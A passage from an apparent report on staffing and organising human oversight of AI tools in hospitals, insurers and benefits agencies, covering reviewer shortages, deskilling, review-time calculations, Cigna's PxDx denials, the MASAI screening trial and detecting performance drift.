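Pay is one reason qualified reviewers are scarce. In March 2026, a Nottingham hospital trust offered a safety officer £55,690 to £62,682 a year, according to NHS Jobs' *Clinical Safety Officer* (2026). In January, another NHS Jobs advert offered £65,000 to £70,000 for a similar post at HCA, a private hospital group in London, though London's living costs may explain some of the difference. The Nottingham salary may attract a senior nurse, but hospitals that want a radiologist face a bigger obstacle, because consultants in England earn more than £100,000 and would have to take a large pay cut to do the job full-time.

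Software companies can also hire the same people. A doctor who understands both head CT and machine learning is useful to the company that makes the bleed detector, which can spread the doctor's salary over sales to many hospitals, while a single hospital has to cover it from the savings from one installation. Public employers with fixed pay scales are even less able to compete.

To become a clinical informatician in the US, a doctor who has finished specialist training has to spend two more years as a fellow before earning a full specialist's salary. Medicare subsidises most specialist training in hospitals but has not traditionally paid for clinical informatics fellowships, so hospitals have to find the money elsewhere.

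The work also has no clear career path. A partner at the consultancy KPMG India, writing in Business Today, argues that people see reviewing as a job with limited career value, which puts off those with the best judgment. This is one consultant's opinion, but the NHS evidence is consistent with it. The researchers who surveyed safety officers call for a formal career path with several levels of competence, as other safety-critical industries have. A nurse who becomes an excellent safety officer may have to move into general management to earn more.

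Reviewing also takes time away from patients and clients. When a department with too few radiologists releases one to study override rates, somebody else has to read that person's scans or patients wait longer. Everybody can see the waiting list grow right away, whereas a change in the software's accuracy may go unnoticed for months. A manager under pressure will usually put the radiologist back on scans, even if the hospital would benefit more from the monitoring.

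Reviewers who learn a system have to keep learning it, because an update, like those to RAPID ICH and the Allegheny tool, can immediately make their knowledge of the old version out of date. A radiologist's knowledge of anatomy lasts for a whole career, so an hour spent on a medical course stays useful for longer than an hour spent on one product's failures. Employers who pay only for initial training will have fewer reviewers who understand the current system, even if nobody leaves.

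### Measured and inferred shortages

Vacancy rates for doctors and data specialists do not show how many people understand both fields. A hospital might fill all 20 of its radiology posts and all five of its analyst posts without employing anyone who does. Another might have six radiology vacancies and still employ a radiologist who has studied its bleed detector for years. Reports about AI often combine the two shortages and conclude that people with both skills must be scarcer still. They probably are, but the conclusion does not follow from the two figures.

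Measuring a shortage of dual-skilled people directly would require counting the posts that need both skills, the qualified people willing to take them at the going salary, and the posts that stay empty. Clinical informatics has a count of qualified people but no good estimate of the number of AI oversight posts. The NHS survey covers hours worked but not failed recruitment. For social work, there are separate figures for social workers and government data staff, but none for people who could do both jobs.

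Some signs of difficulty are more direct. Hampshire and Isle of Wight Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Safety Officer*, a job advert that closed in March 2026, acknowledges that not every candidate will have all the required skills. Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK* reports a 2024 survey in which safety officers said there was too little capacity for managing digital risk and too little support from senior leaders. But one advert is little evidence about a national labour market, and the professional network whose members were surveyed sponsored the article.

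Part of the problem is that experts have not agreed on who counts as qualified, which Gaube and colleagues list among the fundamental questions that research on oversight still has to answer. The size of the shortage depends heavily on the role a hospital is trying to fill. It may already have several radiologists who have studied one tool's error record, but none who can also investigate why the tool's accuracy changed.

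### How AI use can shrink the future supply

Using AI may weaken the skills that reviewers need to correct it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. The centres then performed colonoscopies with or without AI, depending on the date.

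The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

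The most obvious explanation is that the doctors had begun to rely on the software to draw their attention and searched less carefully when it was off. Because the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, something else that changed at the same time, such as the centres' workload, could also explain the result. Counting the examinations with AI, the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have hurried or become tired.

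The examinations done with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they found before the software arrived. If loss of skill were the only change, the software should have made up for at least some of it, and it may have. But a change in patients or workload could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% is small enough to be due to chance, so these figures are not enough to identify the cause.

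Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. A doctor who has become less attentive might recover after a week of working without AI, whereas one who has lost the ability to recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to assign some doctors to use AI and others not to, then test both groups without it several times. Until someone does this, the study is a good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but weak evidence that AI permanently reduces their skill.

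If the effect is real, ordinary workforce statistics would not show it. All 19 doctors would still be licensed and count as experienced specialists, even though they had become worse at spotting what the software missed. The number of reviewers would stay the same while h, the share of wrong outputs they correct, fell.

People who are still training may never acquire the skill at all. The KPMG partner points out that credit analysts and insurance claims staff develop judgment by doing simple cases, making mistakes and being corrected. Companies often automate that junior work first, which removes the jobs where people used to gain the experience needed to oversee the software.

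The same could happen in breast screening. If readings fell by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, a screening service that kept all its readers would give each of them 44% less practice. To keep each reader's practice constant, it would have to cut the number of readers by 44%, and it would probably have fewer places for trainees. The readings that disappear are mostly of low-risk mammograms, so trainees might lose little by missing some of them. But radiologists learn what a normal breast looks like by seeing thousands of normal ones, and they need that knowledge to dismiss a false alarm.

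Nobody has yet followed a generation of trainees through a workplace where AI does most of the junior work. The Allegheny study also leaves open how skills develop in hotline screeners hired after the tool arrived. Any effect on the supply of reviewers would take years to appear, since today's trainees will not become senior reviewers until well into the 2030s. By then, the people who could have taught them to work without AI may have retired.

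### Whether existing staff can fill the gap

AI could also ease the shortage by freeing experts' time to review AI systems. If AI removes 44% of the reading done by ten radiologists at a screening service, it frees the equivalent of more than four posts. A small part of that time would be enough to investigate overrides and check a sample of the scans the software had cleared.

Managers decide whether radiologists get that time. NHS planning rules require productivity to rise by 2% a year, and the safety officer researchers warn that this puts fast deployment in conflict with careful safety work. In an understaffed council, a social worker who saves an hour on notes is more likely to be assigned another family than given an hour for checking. AI can free up time for its own oversight only if employers set aside part of the time saved before other work fills it.

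A second argument for optimism is that existing staff can learn enough without becoming specialists. This is fairly convincing for case reviewers, since a radiologist already knows how a bleed looks on CT and mainly needs the tool's local error record, which takes minutes to read if someone has summarised it on one page. The KPMG partner similarly suggests recruiting reviewers from experienced professionals whose jobs AI is changing, which would also keep their knowledge in the organisation.

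The old route into clinical informatics shows that working doctors can also learn the more technical role. But it required at least three years of regular informatics work, and a hospital that wants a system monitor next spring cannot wait that long. Demand is also growing. According to Conteh and colleagues, the US regulator had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025. A hospital will probably find radiologists who can review individual outputs long before it finds someone to compile the tool's local error record, and the radiologists will have little to learn from without that record.

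## How many reviewers a system needs

An organisation that can find qualified reviewers still has to work out how many it needs. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

reviewers needed = outputs per day × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day

Productive minutes are those a person actually spends reviewing, after breaks, meetings and training.

### A worked example

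An imaginary benefits agency has an AI system that makes 2,000 recommendations a day. A proper review takes 6 minutes, and each reviewer has 6 productive hours a day. Reviewing everything takes 12,000 minutes a day, which is the work of 33.3 people, so the agency needs 34. If it has only 4, each recommendation gets 43 seconds, which may be enough to spot a wrong name but not to open the claimant's file.

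The real number is higher, for several reasons:

- **Leave:** If the agency works 260 days a year and each reviewer is present for 220 of them, it has to employ 40 people.
- **Peaks:** On a day with 3,000 recommendations, 34 reviewers can handle 2,040 and leave 960 unread. On normal days they have room for only 40 extra, so clearing the backlog takes 24 working days.
- **Second opinions:** If 5% of cases need another 15 minutes from a colleague, that adds the work of about four people. If two people have to check every case separately, as the EU will require for some face recognition systems, the number doubles.

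The time each review takes is the hardest figure to estimate, partly because disagreeing with a system usually takes longer than agreeing with it. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes 5 minutes and overriding one takes 25, because the reviewer has to gather evidence and write down reasons. If reviewers override 5% of recommendations, the average review takes 6 minutes. An agency that timed only the acceptances would hire about a sixth too few people, and reviewers who fell behind could catch up by accepting more recommendations.

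### Reviewing a random sample

The agency could instead review a random 10% of recommendations, which takes only 4 people. But if 1% of the recommendations are wrong, the reviewers see about 2 of the day's 20 errors, and the rest go through unread. Under the UK's draft guidance, these spot checks would not count as human involvement in the decisions nobody reviewed.

Sampling is more useful for measuring how often the system is wrong. If the error rate jumped from 1% to 10%, the sample would contain about 20 errors a day instead of 2, and the agency could notice within a day or two. A rise from 1% to 2% would take a few weeks to stand out from ordinary variation.

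Reviewers' own mistakes can make this measurement less reliable. The reviewers in the earlier example correct 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly change 2% of right ones. In a daily sample of 200, they would override about one real error and four correct recommendations. If the system's error rate doubled, total overrides would rise only from about five to six. The agency therefore needs someone else to decide whether the reviewer or the system was right in each disagreement before counting it, which is manageable at five a day.

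### Seconds per claim at Cigna

The best-documented case of very short reviews comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). The system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for that test or treatment. If it is not, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can sign off denials in batches.

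According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work. Assuming 40 working days of 6 productive hours, the formula gives these staffing levels for the same 300,000 claims:

| Time per claim | Total time | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | Less than half of one |
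| 30 seconds | 2,500 hours | 11 |
| 6 minutes | 30,000 hours | 125 |

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. It first called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was built to speed up payment of routine claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides in a lawsuit submitted to a federal court in California, the company called the figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

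ProPublica also reported that a company spreadsheet credited one doctor with 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022, which allows a rough check that does not depend on the disputed average. Even if the doctor had spent six hours every working day on these claims alone, each would have received about seven seconds. Former Cigna doctors said the spreadsheet counted denials, while Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. If the count is right, the doctor had time to glance at a code but not to read a patient's records.

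PxDx is a much simpler tool than the AI systems discussed so far. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and says it has used the process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments. The staffing problem is the same for a more advanced system, because the software can produce recommendations far faster than a doctor can check them.

Cost largely explains why Cigna did not hire more doctors. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would stop payment on 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so an ordinary review would have cost more than it saved. Cigna had previously paid for the test without looking at the file. It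 therefore had to choose between paying unchecked claims and denying them with very little checking, and it added the test to the list.

### What courts and regulators have done

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the court dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and found three patients could not challenge PxDx because it had not processed their claims. But it allowed other patients to argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken a California law that reserves such medical decisions for qualified clinicians. The judge reasoned that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took.

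The case is still open. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) says that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and it proposes a timetable running into 2027. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients asked the court on 30 October to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members. The documents and testimony may eventually provide a better figure for the time per claim.

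In May 2023, ProPublica reported that a committee of the US House of Representatives had asked Cigna for documents, that several state insurance regulators wanted to look more closely, and that two accreditation bodies had opened investigations. None of them appears to have published a final decision on PxDx.

Appeals can correct some bad denials, but Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. He lost the internal appeal and won only when an outside reviewer examined the records, seven months after the test.

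Appeals are also a poor measure of the error rate. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, patients appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong is probably lower than 80%. To find the true share, an insurer would have to fully review a random sample of its denials.

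When an organisation has too few reviewers and will not shorten reviews, people wait longer for decisions. Medicare's WISeR pilot requires a clinician to review refusals. Senator Cantwell's office reported in April 2026 that the University of Washington's medical system was waiting an average of 15 to 20 days under the pilot for answers that used to take one to three. Almost 100 of its patients were waiting for steroid injections for pain. A shortage of reviewers could explain the delay, but so could missing paperwork or problems with the new software.

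### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more careful way to save reviewers' time. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but an AI system's risk score determined whether a second radiologist would read it too. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

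The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in equal numbers to AI-supported or standard screening. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, the 44% cut in readings leaves about 1.1, so only around one mammogram in ten got a second reader.

Fewer readings would not be worthwhile if radiologists missed more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares rates of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026).

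That is 12% fewer, a difference of around 11 cancers with about 53,000 women in each group. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, though ecancer presents it as a reduction. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and it did.

The interval cancers also make it possible to estimate the sensitivity of screening:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

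Detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women give a sensitivity of about 80% with AI and 74% without it. The difference was statistically significant, and epocrates reports the same specificity, 98.5%, in both groups. Sensitivity was higher with AI mainly because screening found more cancers. Some of these extra cancers might have grown too slowly to cause harm, so interval cancers are an important separate check.

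The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a service can use far fewer readings without missing more cancers. The remaining reader also had the AI's marks to work with, so the trial does not show that one of the two readers had been useless. The result required more than two years of follow-up. A benefits agency that let software choose which claims get a full review would rarely have an equally clear record of what it missed.

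### Choosing cases by risk or uncertainty

The imaginary agency could apply the same principle by sending its 4 reviewers the 10% of recommendations to which the system assigns the lowest confidence. How much this helps depends on how many of the errors are in that 10%. The table below compares the options, again assuming a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs.

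| What people review each day | Reviewers | Errors they see | Errors they correct | Right outputs they spoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 34 | 20 | 12 | 40 |
| A random 200 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The least certain 200, if they contain 12 of the errors | 4 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| The least certain 200, if they contain only 4 of the errors | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

When uncertainty predicts errors well, 4 reviewers correct more than half as many errors as 34 would, and they wrongly override far fewer correct outputs. Reviewing everything lowers accuracy here because the 1% error rate is below this reviewer's break-even rate of 3.2%. It could still be worthwhile if missed errors do much more harm than wrong overrides.

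In the last row, the system is often confidently wrong. Sixteen of the day's 20 errors never reach a reviewer, and the 4 reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. The agency would not see this in its override figures, which cover only the cases people reviewed.

Confident errors are also likely to have something in common. If the Geneva hospital had asked radiologists to check only the scans that its bleed detector flagged or rated with low confidence, and the software was confident about the six chronic subdural bleeds it missed, no radiologist would have checked those scans. Similarly, a benefits system trained before a change in the law could make thousands of outdated recommendations with high confidence. MASAI kept one reader, instead of two, for mammograms with low risk scores, but the eye-tracking study suggests that AI prompts can make that reader less likely to find a cancer.

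One remedy is to also review a random sample of the cases where the system is confident. If the agency checks 100 of these a day, it needs 5 reviewers instead of 4. Suppose the remaining 1,800 recommendations contain 8 errors, a rate of 0.44%. Over 60 working days, the sample would include about 27 errors, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.6% if reviewers recognised them all. This is slow, but the agency would learn about errors that reviewers might never see if they checked only the most uncertain cases. It could also sample more heavily when errors would share a cause, such as after a software update.

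An organisation can also choose which cases people review by how much harm a mistake would do, as the US rules on refusals of care do, but it then needs another way to check the cases that go through without review.

Risk scores also affect staffing by making the workload depend on the system. In the London breast screening trial, an outdated cut-off led the AI to recommend further tests for about three times as many women at one service as the first human readers did. If a similar fault tripled the share of the agency's recommendations that went to reviewers, it would need 10 people for its uncertain cases alone. With 4, each case would get 2.4 minutes instead of 6, at a time when errors might be more common.

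Some organisations sort cases by confidence and still record that a person reviewed all of them. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, describes insurance reviewers who concentrate on complex claims, look over the rest for irregularities and approve the whole batch. The software then stores a name and a time for every claim, so an auditor could not tell from the record which claims anyone had read. The article comes from a company that sells software to health plans, which has a commercial interest in the problem.

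Reviewing every claim is unrealistic for the industry as a whole. Knight puts US insurers' volume at more than 5 billion claims a year. If each review took 6 minutes and each reviewer worked 6 productive hours a day for 220 days a year, reviewing them all would take about 380,000 full-time reviewers. Most claims are routine and insurers pay them, so full review is also unnecessary. The practical decisions are which claims to leave unreviewed and whether to have someone check that selection.

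### The work that follows an alert

The formula includes the time to check an output, but not the work a correct alert creates for other people. An AI tool that finds signs of heart disease on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is useful only if the patient can then get an ultrasound and see a cardiologist.

*As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that hospital leaders discussed a shortage of staff at a conference in April 2026. Sri Adusumalli, a cardiologist and the chief health information officer at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, said that people are terrible at watching over algorithms and also that "there are not enough humans." At Jefferson Health, also in Philadelphia, staff built a system that searches a year of old MRI scans for possible neurological conditions. Luis Taveras, Jefferson's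 chief digital officer, said the results were good but the team was too small to handle them. The executives were speaking about their own hospitals and gave no staffing figures, but all of them described the shortage as extending beyond the people who check AI outputs.

A hospital can estimate this work in much the same way. Suppose a tool reads 2,000 ECGs a day and flags 3% of them, and each of the 60 flagged patients needs a 45-minute ultrasound. That adds 2,700 minutes of scanning a day, which requires 8 more people. If the department has room for only 40 extra scans a day, the queue grows by 20 patients every day, and after 60 working days 1,200 people are waiting. Patients whose doctors referred them because of symptoms may be in the same queue, so a tool that finds disease in apparently healthy people could delay care for sicker ones.

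The size of this effect varies widely. In MASAI, specificity was the same in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm with or without AI. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, which meant roughly 7% more women needed follow-up. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, but they could not take over the surgeons' share of the extra work, so hospitals have to do the calculation separately for each profession.

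Michael Pfeffer, the chief information officer of Stanford Health Care in California, said at the conference that hospitals should work out how many more staff a tool would require before they introduce it. Stanford asks, for example, how many more cardiologists it would need if software started to analyse its heart ultrasounds. Pfeffer argued that if the tool is good enough to justify the work, the hospital should first expand the services that receive the patients.

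Pfeffer also thinks that having a person check every output is neither feasible nor always necessary, since doctors who trust AI will not verify every summary. Pfeffer sees people as most important where someone has to act, such as when AI detects that a patient is getting worse from a lack of fluids and a clinician has to give them. But giving fluids is a different task from judging whether the alert is right, which can be difficult when the patient has heart failure. A hospital that expects the same nurse to do both tasks has to allow enough time for them.

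## Splitting oversight between domain experts and technical staff

A hospital that cannot find one person who understands both head CT and the AI tool it uses to detect bleeds can divide the oversight role. Radiologists check individual scans, an analyst tracks the totals across scans, and a senior clinician decides whether to keep using the tool. Each is easier to hire than someone with both kinds of knowledge. But each sees only part of a problem, so the arrangement depends on them sharing information.

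### How a suspected error passes through the team

Suppose a radiologist on a night shift finds a chronic subdural bleed on a scan that the software did not flag. In Gaube and colleagues' head CT example, the problem passes from the radiologist to the safety officer and then to the governance committee. The clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected diagnoses and tell the vendor. The process can break down at any of these steps:

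1. The radiologist has to notice the miss. A reader who relies on the software may overlook the bleed too, and then nobody learns of the error.
2. The radiologist has to report it. Correcting the patient's report solves the problem for that patient, so a busy radiologist may stop there. Some hospitals also pay outside companies to read scans at night, and those radiologists may use a different AI tool and not know where to send a complaint. If the complaint goes to IT staff, they may find that the software ran normally and close the ticket.
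3. The safety officer has to check whether the error recurs, which requires a record of the software's result for every scan. Overall figures can hide the pattern. If a hospital sees 200 bleeds a year and eight are chronic subdurals, an update that made the tool miss six of those eight would lower its overall sensitivity by only 3 percentage points.
4. Someone has to limit or stop the tool. The committee may meet once a month, and staff may not know who can act sooner. They may also have grown used to the fault because it has not yet seriously harmed anyone.
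5. The vendor has to hear about the fault and be able to investigate it. It needs the software version and example scans, which privacy rules can make hard to send. If it fixes the fault, someone has to tell the night shift, or radiologists will keep allowing for a weakness that no longer exists.

Reporting has a large effect on how long all this takes:

days until an investigation = reports needed ÷ (misses per day × share noticed × share of those reported)

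In Geneva, the software missed six chronic subdural bleeds in 2,153 scans. A hospital with the same rate and 30 head CTs a day would have one such miss about every 12 days. If radiologists notice 80% of the misses and report half of those, and the safety officer investigates after three reports, the investigation starts after about 90 days. If they report only a tenth of the misses they notice, it starts after about 15 months.

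Even a complaint that reaches the vendor may not reach other hospitals. According to an older Pew Charitable Trusts article, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had introduced Epic's sepsis model since 2017, but nobody had to report centrally when faulty AI affected a patient's care. The EU AI Act's duty to tell the authorities about risks could help once it applies, if the authorities pass the warnings on.

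### A decline that no case reviewer could see at Penn

Sometimes no case reviewer has anything to report. The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses a tool that estimates a cancer outpatient's chance of dying within 180 days. If the estimate is at least 10%, the tool prompts the oncologist to consider talking with the patient about their wishes for treatment and the end of life.

In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined 237,336 appointments from January 2019 to December 2020. The algorithm rated patients as high-risk at 35.0% of appointments before the pandemic and 28.2% from June to December 2020, although overall mortality was similar.

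KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* says the tool became seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die. That figure probably comes from the 6.8-point fall in the share of appointments the tool rated high-risk, which is not a measure of accuracy. The tool's sensitivity fell by more. Among patients who died within 180 days, it had flagged 58.8% before the pandemic and 42.3% in the later period, based on each patient's first appointment in each period. Based on a randomly chosen appointment, the figure fell from 71.5% to 59.8%. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with patients who needed one.

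Missing blood tests were one likely cause. The tool uses laboratory results from the previous six months, and the share of appointments without any such results rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for appointments without recent results and 14.0% for those with them. A very ill patient who avoided the laboratory for fear of infection could therefore get a low risk score.

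The missing tests probably explain only part of the decline. If the share without results had stayed at 17.7%, the average predicted risk in the later period would have been about 11.8% instead of 11.0%. Before the pandemic it was 13.2%, so the missing tests account for roughly 0.8 of the 2.2-point fall. Even this estimate may be too high, because some patients who skipped tests were probably healthier.

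An oncologist could not have seen the decline from individual cases, because the lack of a prompt looks the same whether the patient is at low risk or the tool has missed something. An oncologist with 20 appointments a week would have seen about seven high-risk ratings a week before the pandemic and five or six afterwards, a drop within the normal weekly variation of about two. Across the health system's roughly 9,700 monthly appointments, there would have been about 660 fewer high-risk ratings each month. A system monitor watching that total could have noticed the drop within weeks.

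The monitor would also have had to choose the right measure. Sensitivity can only be calculated six months later, when it is clear who has died. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the final version of the study, found no marked decline in calibration (how well predicted risks match actual death rates) or overall discrimination (how well the tool ranks patients by risk). An analyst who tracked only those two measures could have concluded that the tool was working normally. Counting high-risk ratings and missing tests would have given an earlier warning, and oncology staff could have explained why the tests were missing.

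Detecting slower declines requires a fixed point of comparison. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a risk score used by the US Veterans Health Administration and measured changes before the pandemic separately from those during it. Parikh told the HMP Global Learning Network that the share of high-risk ratings that proved right fell by 4% over five years, which meant about 18,000 additional false positives by 2021. A monitor who compared each month only with the previous one would probably have missed such a gradual change.

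### Who is accountable in US hospitals

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI already divide the responsibility for evaluating it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief, report these answers from a 2024 survey:

| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
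| More than one body | 74% |
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| A clinical decision support committee | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

The survey shows whom hospitals assigned to the work, but not whether those people are competent. One person answered for each hospital, usually the chief information officer, and 51% of hospitals responded. The survey counts a committee even if it sits at the headquarters of a hospital group and has no radiologist or data scientist. The question was about evaluating tools, so the answers do not show who can switch one off.

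The low figure for IT staff may not mean that hospitals lack technical knowledge, since data scientists may sit on the committees. A quarter of hospitals named four accountable bodies, which could mean that they check their tools thoroughly or that each body leaves the work to the others.

Most hospitals also said they evaluated their tools' accuracy. But Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a panel that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, KFF Health News reported. That seems too sweeping, given how closely researchers at Penn measured their tool's decline, but Penn is a large academic centre and few hospitals have a comparable research team.

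### A hospital committee

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's clinical AI committee used its authority to deactivate Epic's sepsis model because of false alarms, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many patients had a fever from a virus. In a case like this, technical staff can count the extra alerts, and doctors can explain why fever has become a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis.

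The committee acted on the model's false alarms, which were more visible than the sepsis cases it missed. Michigan researchers found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in data from 2018 and 2019. False alarms interrupt staff at work, but a missed case produces no alert, so a committee that waits for complaints is likely to hear about false alarms first, even when the missed cases do more harm.

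Advice on who should sit on an oversight committee is fairly consistent. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, recommend expertise in both the AI system and its clinical use. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, adds developers, ethical and legal experts, and patients. But a larger committee is harder to convene quickly, and most of these additional members contribute more to deciding whether to adopt a tool than to deciding urgently whether to suspend it.

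In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, oversight combines a committee with one named clinical owner for each tool. Before deployment, the committee approves the eligible patients, the prohibited uses, the measures to monitor, how often to review them and how staff report incidents. The hospital also keeps its own record of the software version instead of relying on the vendor, so a safety officer could check whether missed bleeds became more common after an update.

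Published staffing figures are rare. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told KFF Health News that auditing two models there for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. That is about 58 hours per model, so a hospital that audited 20 models a year would need 1,150 hours, or most of one full-time post. It would also need staff to monitor the models between audits and investigate complaints.

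The time an audit takes from start to finish may be a bigger problem than the hours of work involved. Spread over eight to ten months, 115 hours is about three hours a week. If a vendor updates its software every six months, an audit at this pace would finish after the hospital had replaced the version it examined. A hospital could finish sooner by giving a few people protected time for the audit, even if the total hours stayed the same.

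### Monitoring within a radiology department

A radiology department can monitor a tool more continuously because its radiologists also interpret each scan themselves. An analyst can set up a program to compare the bleed detector's results with the radiologists' final reports and list the disagreements, and a senior radiologist then decides who was right. The department then doesn't have to rely on busy colleagues to report errors. In the head CT example, Gaube and colleagues also have senior staff monitor IT tickets, processing times and changes after updates, which can reveal technical faults that don't appear in the reports.

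The radiologist's workload depends on the tool's accuracy. A department with 900 head CTs a month and a detector as inaccurate as the Danish one would have about 225 disagreements to settle. At three minutes each, they would take a radiologist 11 hours a month. A detector with the Geneva tool's false alarm rate would produce about 42 false alarms a month, which would take about two hours to review, plus time for the missed bleeds. The analyst would work mostly at the start and after changes to the tool or the hospital's software.

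This comparison cannot find errors that the radiologist and the software share. If a radiologist misses a bleed because the software did not flag it (automation bias), the two results agree, so the scan never appears on the list and the software looks more accurate than it is. The department can find some of these errors by checking the earlier scans of patients who come back with a bleed within a few weeks, or by asking a second radiologist to read a random sample of scans without seeing either result.

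### Shared services for small organisations

A small hospital may have neither an analyst nor enough cases to find a pattern. With five head CTs a day and the earlier assumptions (80% of misses noticed and half of those reported), it would need about 18 months to collect three reports of missed chronic subdural bleeds. A service that collected reports from 20 such hospitals would have three in less than a month.

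Sharing the work could also save staff time. If 20 hospitals each spent 115 hours auditing the same two models, the total would be 2,300 hours. If two-thirds of the work were the same everywhere and a shared service did it once, the total would be about 840 hours. The two-thirds figure is an assumption, and the actual saving would depend on how similar the hospitals' software and records are.

The vendor could provide this service because it already works with every customer, but it has a commercial reason to describe a fault as a local problem and often cannot see what later happened to the patients. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers the task of tracking drift, while the organisations that use a product check that it is safe in their own workflow. However, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should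 Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found a plan for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring what a language model does across many tasks, which could include summarising records, instead of checking each use separately. Under this proposal, hospitals could share the monitoring without sharing data or models, but they would need to document and log their use in the same way. A small hospital with poor records would have to improve them before it could take part.

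A shared oversight service still needs someone at each site. In the London breast screening trial, the same AI led to different rates of further tests at the two screening services, even after the team raised the cut-off. A central analyst would see that difference but might not know whether it came from the women screened, the equipment or the way staff worked. A local radiographer could answer some of those questions if the hospital has told the oversight service whom to call.

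### Whether anyone is responsible

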